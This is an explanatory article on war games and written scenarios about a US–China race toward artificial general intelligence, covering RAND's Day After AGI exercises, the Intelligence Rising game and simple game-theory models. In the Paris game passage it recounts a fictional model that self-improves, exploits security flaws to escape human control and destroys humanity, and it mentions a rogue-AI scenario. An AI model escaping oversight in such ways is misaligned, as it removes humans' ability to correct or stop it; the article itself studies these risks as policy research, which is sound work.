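# War games and written scenarios of US–China crises near artificial general intelligence

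## How a crisis exercise works

In a crisis exercise, people play decision-makers and work through an invented emergency. Governments and armed forces have used such exercises for decades to think about wars they hoped to avoid. Since about 2020, researchers, think tanks and a few governments have staged them about artificial intelligence (AI), often with the United States and China as the rivals. In these exercises, one country seems close to building artificial general intelligence, and the other has to decide how to respond. Some writers have instead written long stories about the same crisis.

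### Why a rival's progress might count as a crisis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks, but definitions of the threshold differ. Billy Perrigo's TIME article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* requires only human-level or superhuman thinking across a wide variety of tasks. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues note in *Infinite Potential* (2025) that other definitions depend on how quickly such a system could become superhuman. The organisers of each exercise therefore set their own threshold, and a player who hears that China "has AGI" may picture anything from a system that can do office work without tiring to one that can out-think a military's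 general staff.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside any human's control.

According to TIME, officials believe that AGI would speed up surveillance, weapons research and cyberattacks, and that the first country to have it might find a way to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal or steal its best-kept secrets. A government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack would find it risky to wait and see whether its rival can do this. The lead might also last, because an AI system good enough to do AI research could build a better successor, which could do the same, and a head start of some months might grow into a gap the other side never closes. This lasting benefit of reaching AGI first is called the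 first-mover advantage. If it is real, the side that is behind has its best chance to act before its rival reaches AGI, and the side that is ahead knows this, so a crisis could start while AGI is still only a rumour.

Many well-placed people doubt the premise of these exercises. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought the idea of runaway self-improvement was overblown. If rivals can copy an AI system within months, a Chinese AGI looks more like an industrial problem than an emergency. Players disagree about this too. In *Infinite Potential*, a companion report with the same main title, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants in RAND sessions about a Chinese push for AGI argued for a more aggressive American response if they expected a first-mover advantage. Others worry less about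 who wins than about a hurried winner losing control of its own system, so they see the race itself as the emergency.

### Discussion exercises, war games and written scenarios

In a discussion exercise, everyone plays the same government. In RAND's AGI sessions, ten to sixteen people talk through a crisis, typically as the senior officials who advise the US president, while a script sets China's actions. Notetakers record what the players want to do, but nobody responds on China's behalf. Organisers usually call this a tabletop exercise, a name that covers any crisis exercise played by talking around a table rather than moving forces on a map, including some in which the rival has its own team.

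An exercise is a war game when opposing sides make moves that affect each other. *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* (Paul, Welch and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules of one that the US Marine Corps has for its specialists in information operations. Two teams compete, each supporting its own side in an invented conflict, and a formal procedure settles the results. The main reason to run a war game is that it can produce a chain of threats and counter-threats that none of its designers had in mind.

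A written scenario has no players, so its authors choose every move for every side. Defence planners have long used such scenarios as raw material for games. In the late 1980s the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment, whose office studies long-term military competition, wanted more variety in official games. *How Nuclear War Might Start* (Digby, Millot and Schwabe, 1988) presents a set of stories about conflicts in the early 21st century, written in response. An author has time to work out consequences that a team with twenty minutes to decide would miss. But the story includes only moves the author thought of, and the author also chooses the ending, so a written scenario is evidence of what its authors find plausible.

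### One turn of play

In an invented example, twelve people meet for an afternoon. Six play the US president's advisers and six, in the next room, play China's leaders. The facilitator, who leads the exercise, gives the American team an inject, which is new information that organisers give players as the story develops. Satellite pictures and an intercepted message suggest that an AI system now does most of the research at a laboratory near Hefei. One American player wants to telephone Beijing, but another thinks the message was planted. With two minutes left to decide, the team orders a covert cyberattack on the laboratory's data centre.

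The next step is adjudication, which means deciding whether the attack works. The organisers may have written a rule, for instance that attacks on a well-defended site fail unless the team has already paid for better cyber forces. The facilitator may instead roll a die and let the attack succeed on a four or higher, or simply rule from experience. Suppose the facilitator rolls a five, announces that the laboratory has lost two weeks of work and, using their own judgement, adds that its engineers have found traces of an intruder. The Chinese team receives a different inject: the data centre has failed, and the security service suspects the Americans but cannot prove it. The Chinese players cannot know that half the American team wanted to telephone. They send warships towards Taiwan, and the turn ends.

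The whole afternoon is one run. In a second run the next week, the organisers give the same opening inject to twelve other people, who, unlike the first group, telephone Beijing. Comparing the two runs hints at how much depended on who was in the room. The comparison is less informative about what a real cyberattack would have led to, because the facilitator caused part of the escalation by choosing to leave the traces. In a discussion exercise, the facilitator would not have rolled a die. The Americans' order would have gone into the notes, and the next turn would have opened with an inject that the organisers had written weeks before, regardless of how the argument went.

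### From nuclear crises to AGI

Exercises in which people play political leaders go back to the early Cold War. In the 1950s, analysts at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force, developed political games in which teams played governments and referees judged their moves. The Pentagon later ran its own crisis games. Marc Dean Millot, who co-wrote the nuclear-war stories of 1988, later helped lead the RAND project that gave today's AGI exercises their format.

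That project dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The Soviet Union had just broken up, and the Air Force wanted to know how the United States should respond to new nuclear powers. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the project's four fictional crises: a Soviet arsenal that had slipped from central control, a nuclear-armed challenger in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. Groups of six to twelve acted as the president's advisers and went through three steps. On "The Day Of", they faced a dangerous change in the nuclear balance and wrote the president a memo recommending a decision. On "The Day After", someone had used a nuclear weapon, and they wrote another memo. Then they went back months or years, to "The Day Before", and considered what policy might have prevented or softened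 the crisis. This last step produced a list of things to do now.

The RAND team had considered other methods. A review of published work would have covered only the few people who publish, interviews would have taken too long, and a questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more exact than they were. The team also considered and rejected a two-sided game in which one group played the new nuclear power. Each game might have unfolded differently, which would have made the players' choices hard to compare, and the researchers would have been too busy running the games to observe them. Without a second side, the exercise had no opponent who could surprise anyone, and discussion exercises on AGI have the same limitation.

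Of the 239 people who took part in at least one exercise, 71 came from the headquarters staff of the Air Force, which sponsored the exercises, or from RAND, which organised them. The researchers chose participants for their range of opinion and claimed no statistical relevance for the findings, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. The results might have been hard to get from a survey. Most players leaned, unhappily, towards staying out of the Soviet and South Asian crises. In the Middle East and Korea, where they saw large American interests at stake, the dominant view favoured military action, with a strong preference for avoiding nuclear weapons.

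RAND next applied the method to attacks on computer networks, then a new worry for the Pentagon. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times over five months in 1995, revising it between runs, for senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries. In the scenario, set around the year 2000, the United States and its allies are in conflict with Iran over a threat to Saudi Arabia. The designers had also drafted a crisis in which China moves against Taiwan, but they preferred the Gulf, partly because any clash with China would have raised the possibility of nuclear war and partly because the players knew the Gulf better.

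The players never agreed on how serious the threat of network attack was, but in nearly every group opinion shifted during play towards seeing it as more serious. Molander and colleagues report that their own views shifted the same way as they worked on the subject. Perhaps people who spend time on a hard problem come to see how hard it is. The material may also have influenced them, since the designers deliberately put the most severe threats they had come across into one short crisis. The exercise was run six times and kept changing, so its results can't separate these explanations. The same doubt applies to any AGI exercise whose players leave more alarmed than they came.

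RAND's AGI exercises shorten the format to two turns in two hours and require no preparation from players, so that the organisers can repeat a scenario with many groups. Only some of these exercises keep the step in which players go back to the day before.

### Who runs AGI exercises, and what for

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these exercises to prepare policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners for disruption by advanced AI, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. When RAND published its first report on the series, Rich Girven said the goal was preparedness, not prediction. Donors provide part of the money, including Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who have both long funded work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

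Exercises have uses beyond training. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for Washington to handle mainly by making policy in advance, and that it will more likely make policy in response to particular incidents. Exercises then let researchers explore such incidents by recording the questions officials ask under pressure and the powers and plans they find they lack. RAND also presents the games as a way to test strategies. A test needs an outcome that depends on the strategy, which a second turn that the organisers wrote beforehand cannot provide. The games can still show which strategies officials would choose and what they would want to know first.

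Other organisers want to change minds. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderates Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to advanced AI, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". An exercise can both explore and persuade, but a designer who wants to convey urgency has a reason to build a scenario in which delay ends badly.

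Governments have also helped organise exercises. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). The participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of the exercise.

The White House had begun earlier, in 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, started a planning process across several departments to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Sullivan told TIME that officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, including by "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". The Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce sent representatives, as did the White House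 science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The details are still classified, and Sullivan has declined to say how the exercises ended. It is unclear from his description whether separate teams played the two countries, as in a war game, or one group of American officials reasoned through both sides.

In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (2026), Tina Nguyen describes scenarios ranging from trade wars to real wars. Nguyen asked Sullivan whether officials had ever played one in which private companies' interests won out over the government's. Sullivan said every scenario had treated US export controls on advanced AI chips to China as permanent, and that officials had not considered that the United States might loosen them itself. By the time he answered, President Trump had agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its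 second most powerful chip in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Sullivan said the omission was perhaps "a failure of imagination". He had expected the controls to last because the first Trump administration had followed a similar policy.

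## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing war game in which teams play the United States, China and large AI companies as they compete to build advanced AI. Its designers have published an outline of the rules and their recollections of 43 games, while the White House has kept its exercises secret. SXSW London's documentary *Intelligence Rising* (2026) follows a different game, which Marc Warner designed.

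### From free role play to fixed rules

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role play about the future of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. The role play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin spent the next two years developing the idea with James Fox, a computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies AI forecasting.

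*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 early events with between 3 and 70 participants. At first, players picked their own roles, from presidents to campaigners, and could try anything. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers. To discourage too much caution, the designers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely in reality. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, China preparing to found a small city on Mars, and an AGI that informed sources were between 25% and 75% confident was safe.

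Games this varied were hard to compare, and they depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. In 2019 the designers held a five-day workshop in Oxford and wrote a version with fixed teams and rules. The teams were usually the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, though Microsoft or Baidu sometimes replaced one of the companies. The designers had noticed that organisations without a large AI laboratory, or direct power over one, had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. The smaller set of teams also leaves out possible mediators, such as the United Nations.

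### What a team can do

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, describes four to six rounds of about half an hour. Each round represents two years. CSER says games often cover ten to fourteen years and run into the 2030s.

Every team has separate scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion and laws), cyber power and budget. After negotiating with the others, it chooses two actions, at least one of them public. China might spend cyber power to steal research from Alphabet, for example, while Washington offers visas to foreign engineers. Teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the results.

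Teams also assign their "AI talent", a score that covers researchers, data and computing power, to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which each advance opens the way to further ones. An early card, the general language model, gives a team an extra point of talent. Another, automated propaganda, adds a point of soft power. At the top of the tree are two kinds of system: AGI, here meaning a single system that pursues goals, and comprehensive AI services, a collection of AI tools that together can do similar work. The designers call both "radically transformative AI", meaning technology that changes life as much as farming or the steam engine did. The teams' research and the dice determine who develops these systems, whereas in a RAND game the rival's breakthrough is part of the script.

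The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a five or six counts as a success. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each point of talent it put into a project. If a single success is enough, one point of talent gives a 33% chance and four points give about 80%, which helps explain why players spend so much effort recruiting researchers.

A team wins if one of its four powers stays three points above the next highest for a full round, or if it safely develops a system at the top of the tree. Everyone loses if someone builds such a system without enough safety research, or if global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero. The rules don't allow a shared victory, so players who would be happy to see a rival win safely have to give up on winning. Some of the racing that facilitators see must come from this rule.

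### The Paris game

For his TIME article, Perrigo watched 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers play a session in Paris, which Gruetzemacher moderated. About an hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the American team decided to block all chip exports to China. This went further than the export controls that Sullivan's officials had expected to last.

Gruetzemacher told the players that the cut-off had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the world's most advanced chips. The link is plausible, since a China that cannot buy those chips has less to lose if the factories stop working and more to gain by capturing them. But TIME reports no invasion, and the rest of the game centered on AI.

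Research went well, and the technology tree put human-level AI within reach by 2027. That turn, no team spent anything on safety research. Gruetzemacher warned them that an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, assuming they avoided an all-out war first, and that the world might stand a chance if they worked together. The players still distrusted one another's intentions and kept investing in more capable AI rather than in safety research, which was slow and expensive.

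Later in 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. In the game's story, the model then repeatedly improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and wiped out humanity with a new form of nanotechnology.

The players chose the chip cut-off, the spending and the deployment, but the game's design made extinction the result of an unsafe deployment. Another designer might have made the result a damaging accident that left time to try again. Perrigo notes that the rules assume very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The session is therefore decent evidence that a well-informed group can keep racing after an explicit warning, but it provides almost no evidence about what an unsafe AGI would do.

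### What three facilitators remembered

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Futures*, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It is based on the memories of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who ran the games. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own sessions as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. The three then sorted the answers into groups together.

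With this method, the facilitators could seldom give exact frequencies, so they mostly write that something happened in "most" games or "quite a few". At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

### How the races went

When companies did their research in public, a race between them almost always developed. In most games, governments joined in by backing their own companies, and in "a large minority" the states competed directly. Companies spent much time telling both governments how important AI safety was, but they put most of their own research into more capable systems and left safety until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it.

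In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a top-level system the option of waiting. No team chose to wait because of safety concerns, even though many players knew the arguments for caution. Waiting might be easier in a real crisis than it was for these players, who had a rival close behind and a session about to end.

Several teams often reached the top of the tree in the final round, and each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe. If any system was unsafe, the story ended badly. In a hypothetical game where three teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system, all three would be safe only about half the time. A tie can therefore be more dangerous than a clear win, even if the teams are equally careful.

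Even when one side was clearly ahead, the side in second place attacked it in quite a few games to stop it from finishing its AI system. The attackers were usually a government and its home company acting together. The facilitators believe the runners-up felt justified because a rival with such a system might threaten their country's survival. They report that these attacks have made them more worried about a war over AI.

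Theft was one of the most common events in the games, and teams that had neglected security often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their work. Governments also built up cyber power in secret, and the facilitators found this more destabilising than a build-up of armed forces, which everyone could see. Cyber power was often decisive late in the game.

Armed force seldom mattered until the final rounds, and when it did, the conflict was usually over Taiwan. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded the island to get more computing power and took over the factories of TSMC, its main chipmaker. This set American companies back significantly, but disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. The facilitators recall no case in which military conflict improved the ending. Teams lost data centres,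 researchers and safety work, and everyone had a reason to deploy in a hurry.

### Why agreements broke down

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and cheating was common in the games that did. Rushed talks near the end of a game usually failed to satisfy both governments. When they did produce a deal, someone often broke it, and a cyber or military conflict followed in the closing minutes.

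The facilitators sometimes tested a treaty with a "defection check". They secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with strong research capacity cheated. The question may have given some players the idea, although real leaders would consider cheating without being asked.

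Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that lets both democratic and non-democratic governments survive, whichever side wins the race. Without one, the losing side has little reason to hold back. They write that they remain strongly committed to Western values but have grown more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that Western states keep their autonomy. They also recognize that the winner could break such an agreement. To prevent that, the two countries would have to build safeguards into the AI systems and inspect each other's most sensitive research. No rivals have ever cooperated to that extent on a technology so important to their security.

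### Companies and their governments

The players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese company often spent most of the game planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. In quite a few games, they agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

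Late in many games, governments tried to take control of their AI companies. China could usually nationalise a company outright, while the United States more often ended up in a partnership that left the company with the final say over deployment. The facilitators conclude that China generally had more success at coordinating its own side towards safe AI.

The rules were partly responsible for this, however. An American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. Every second round included a US election, which the facilitator decided with a die roll adjusted for events such as unrest or a weak economy. American teams spent much of their time on these elections. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to wreck existing agreements, depending on how the players portrayed the new leader.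 In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher described race conditions as "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". These assumptions about American politics are reasonable, but the games cannot confirm them because the designers built them in.

The finding that governments react too slowly also partly reflects the game's design. Global stability typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round, but the designers had set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. The players still let governments fall behind, and some government teams were working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to a top-level system.

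### The games that went well

Good endings almost always involved coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. States shared research findings, worked together on safety or agreed on common regulation. Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and then signed treaties with strict verification.

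Pausing AI development before anyone reached the top of the technology tree also led to better outcomes. This doesn't contradict the finding that no team delayed deployment on safety grounds, because the pauses came before anyone had a finished system to deploy. The facilitators suspect that such caution is "perhaps less realistic" than the racing.

In almost every game, at least one team pushed for AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through. This often helped steer the game towards a safer deployment, but neither a team's efforts nor a treaty that everybody kept could guarantee one. The facilitator typically still rolled a die to decide the ending, because the designers treat both safe AI and effective global governance of AI as unsolved problems.

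Avin and colleagues reported much the same in 2019, from a small number of games played under the first fixed rules. Cooperation on safety was easier if it began early or if players saw a common threat. In almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. The pattern has held through several changes to the rules, though the same people designed the game and judged the results each time.

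### Weak points the authors admit

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves, supplied the evidence and co-wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic background, and they exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent even when all three match. They also differed in some of their judgments, for example in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe, which could determine the ending.

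People probably remember dramatic games better, and the forms could have provided a partial check on this. Facilitators were asked to rank how strongly eleven themes had featured, including agreements, military threats and espionage. Even for 17 games, those rankings would have been more informative than "quite a few", but the paper does not report them.

The players were not typical of the people who would handle a real crisis. They tended to be younger, better educated and richer than average, and most lived in Europe or North America. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The authors also acknowledge that the game gives the main roles to giant companies, although much smaller ones have led development of some of the best AI products.

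The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to show players that such fast progress was possible and partly to keep world politics recognisable. They now consider the fast version surprisingly accurate. Their claims about how the game changes players' beliefs are only impressions from conversations during and after play, and they were running a separate study with surveys and interviews to test them. They would like other teams, including some in other parts of the world, to build and run their own games about AI so that researchers can compare the results.

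## Three RAND exercises on a Chinese lead in AI

In Intelligence Rising, any team can take the lead, but in most of RAND's AGI exercises the organisers decide beforehand who is ahead, and the players focus on how the United States should respond. In Two Moonshots, American officials hear that China has begun a crash programme to build AGI. In Cyber Surprise, they reportedly face a Chinese AI system for cyber operations that outclasses American defences. Breakwater instead reportedly puts two players in charge of rival AI powers, and each can react to the other.

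### Two hours as the president's advisers

Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise belong to RAND's series of Day After AGI exercises. The ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who agree on advice for the president about defence and foreign affairs. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Smith and colleagues describe the role play as light. A player who represents the Treasury should look after its interests but need not imitate any real secretary. Some groups have no roles and draw on their own experience.

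Turn 1 opens with an expert briefing players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answering their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States wants, what it could do and where each option might lead. Players also consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, which saves time but probably steers groups towards the organisers' own ideas. In turn 2, another briefing changes the crisis, usually for the worse. Before the session ends, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their earlier advice.

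RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months after the day of play and tells players to assume that technology and world politics have otherwise changed little. This lets officials reason from the laws, alliances and weak points they already know. The drawback is that one AI system has leapt ahead while the government's own tools have stayed much the same. A real administration in this position would probably have strong AI systems helping it read intelligence and defend its networks.

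Notetakers record the powers and plans that players say are missing, as well as needs that players only imply. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare notes from several runs of the same scenario to produce a list of preparations. If several groups ask for a way to check a company's claims about its AI, that gap is worth knowing about regardless of how the fictional crisis would have ended. The method is less useful for estimating how often American officials would choose confrontation. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that RAND could not judge which policies were best until it had run a single scenario enough times to look for trends.

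It also matters who plays. Across four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario about rogue AI agents, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one run had nine junior analysts and no current or former principal. For that scenario, RAND first invited officials whose offices worked on AI, then people from other national security agencies and people whom earlier invitees had recommended. RAND wanted officials without technical knowledge as well as experts, because both would have a say in a real crisis. Still, someone who agrees to spend two hours discussing AGI probably takes the idea more seriously than the average cabinet secretary.

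RAND now counts hundreds of runs. The first 52 took place by October 2025 and used nine scenarios. Girven said they totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to an average of 13 or 14 players per two-hour run.

Many runs have little to do with a Chinese lead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet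 members. RAND Europe developed these sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

### Two Moonshots

The Two Moonshots exercise begins with US intelligence agencies reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise.

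Girven describes the same opening as an announcement by China, which would give the players a different problem. A government that announces a huge programme may be boasting, or may hope to frighten its rival into negotiating. A plan uncovered by spies is more likely to be genuine, but a public response could show Beijing how Washington found out.

In either version, China has a budget and a deadline but no AGI. The players have to judge whether the deadline is realistic before they can decide how alarmed to be. The budget can cover chips and data centres but can't guarantee the research advances that might also be necessary, and an intelligence report about a political decision may contain little about the state of the research. Some players could reasonably see a 12-month target as propaganda aimed at the party's own officials, while others could see it as a sign that Chinese researchers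 already know something that makes it plausible.

The players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give AI laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Power plants and grid connections usually take years, so looser regulation would do little about a programme due to finish in 12 months. A government could hand over data within weeks, but it would be giving secrets to companies that foreign spies already have strong reasons to target.

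Turn 2 moves the possible breakthrough to the United States. A leading American AI company reports that its system has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support. The players have to assess a technical claim from a company that stands to gain if they believe it. Their advice about China depends on that assessment, because the United States may already be ahead if the claim is true.

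Foreign instruments can detect the ground shaking from a nuclear test, but an AI system that passes a threshold gives off no such signal, and the experts best able to check it often work for the company or its competitors. The players stressed that the government needed the staff and skills to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad. They also wanted an agreed framework for dealing with AI companies before one of them made a request like this. Girven adds that the framework would have to scale across the leading laboratories. The need for independent checks is probably the most robust finding from the six runs, since it doesn't depend on whether China would really spend $200 billion or on what AGI could do.

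### Countering China or coming to terms with it

The players' advice about China varied much more. Predd and colleagues trace much of the variation to beliefs about first-mover advantage. Players debated exactly how a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to develop AGI would keep its lead. Their views on whether a lead would last influenced how seriously they took measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. A crisis is stable when neither side thinks it would gain by striking first. Measures to hold back a rival's AI programme can weaken that stability by making it riskier for the rival to wait.

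Beliefs about time had a similar effect. Players' estimates of how long they had to act depended on how they defined AGI. If AGI means software that can do most office work, its military effects might take years to appear, because armies have to buy new equipment and learn to use it. If it means a system that rapidly improves itself, the government might have weeks to act. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have cut short the government's normal procedures, including reviews where someone might have questioned the intelligence.

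Players also divided over safety. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up an absolute advantage over China to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals that stops short of an alliance. They thought this would serve human security in the longer term.

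The sessions can't show whether participants' beliefs shaped their advice or the reverse. Someone who already wants to confront China may find it easier to believe in a lasting first-mover advantage, and someone who already favours negotiation may find the safety risks more convincing. RAND could test this by having the expert tell half of the groups in the opening briefing that a rival could copy an AGI within three months, and the other half that it would need ten years. If the two halves then gave different advice, beliefs about first-mover advantage would be at least part of the cause.

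The safety-minded players also had no way to learn whether their preferred policy would work, because in turn 2 the American company makes its claim whether the group has just proposed talks or a campaign to slow China down. The claim would also make China less likely to accept an offer of talks, since its leaders might suspect Washington of proposing restraint only to lock in its own lead. The players could discuss that suspicion, but nobody in the exercise played the Chinese leaders.

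### The race as a two-country choice

RAND has also studied this disagreement with a mathematical model. In the model, each country chooses whether to accelerate its work on AGI by weighing the benefit of being first against the dangers, which include an AGI that nobody controls, amateurs who use AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and a war between great powers.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the players' beliefs mattered so much. Suppose that a country that reaches AGI alone gains 10 points and the other loses 10. Each country that accelerates also adds 4 points of danger for both, because an uncontrolled AGI would threaten both. If both accelerate, neither gains the advantage, and each bears 8 points of danger.

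| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 0, China 0 | US −14, China 6 |
| **US accelerates** | US 6, China −14 | US −8, China −8 |

The United States does better by accelerating, whatever China does. Accelerating gives it 6 instead of 0 if China holds back, and −8 instead of −14 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get −8, although both would get 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

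The game depends on what the players believe. If the advantage is worth A and each country's acceleration adds danger R, a country gains by accelerating whenever A is larger than R. A player who puts R close to zero sees little danger in racing and thinks the United States must not lose. A player who thinks R is larger than A should want the United States to stop even if there is no treaty and China carries on. The difficult case is a danger that is real but smaller than the advantage. Both countries would then gain from an agreement, but each would also gain by breaking it. The players who wanted an entente, and did not simply want America to stop, seem to have had something like this case in mind. Their policy would depend heavily on whether each country could check that the other was keeping the agreement.

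The table assumes that Washington and Beijing agree on the numbers. If American leaders put the danger at 12 and Chinese leaders put it at 4, the Americans would hold back and the Chinese would accelerate. American leaders who expect this have a reason to race even though they worry about safety. Chinese leaders' beliefs about AGI therefore matter a great deal, and players acting as American officials can only guess at them.

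RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by choosing sabotage, so both do. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

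The result for repeated play is surprising because in textbook games the prospect of future rounds often helps rivals cooperate, since a country that cheats can expect to be punished later. That threat loses its force if cheating could settle the contest for good, as an AGI breakthrough might. The last version of the model adds risks that build up over time and could harm both countries, such as misuse of AI. Shared risk also led the safety-minded players in Two Moonshots towards an entente.

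Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that belief in a first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would pose serious risks to American security. They draw on the changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. One was the spread of weapons that could survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines, since a country that can ride out a first strike has less reason to panic. They want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient in a similar way, without disrupting American progress.

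In terms of the table, resilience reduces what a country loses by coming second. If A falls from 10 to 3 while the danger stays at 4, a country no longer gains by accelerating, whatever the other side does. Both camps in Two Moonshots would get something from this, since it would lower the stakes of the race without requiring trust in Beijing. Resilience would fail if AGI brought an advantage too large for any preparation to withstand, as the players who most wanted an aggressive response may have feared.

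### Cyber Surprise

When Girven wrote about the programme in October 2025, RAND still planned to cover Cyber Surprise, among other scenarios, in published reports. In its reported premise, China already has a cyber system that American defences can't match, which is a narrower lead than AGI would be. Officials therefore can't argue about whether the Chinese programme will succeed, as they can in Two Moonshots, and have to work out what China intends to do with the system.

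When players in Robot Insurgency considered the possibility that China had carried out a large cyberattack, they regarded it as an act of war that called for an assertive response. A powerful system that has not been used in an attack gives much less justification for such a response. The United States could strengthen its defences, threaten retaliation or seek an agreement on targets that both sides would leave alone. It could also try to disable the system in advance, but that might start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Establishing who carried out an attack would probably be harder too, since intruders good enough to defeat the defences may also be good at hiding.

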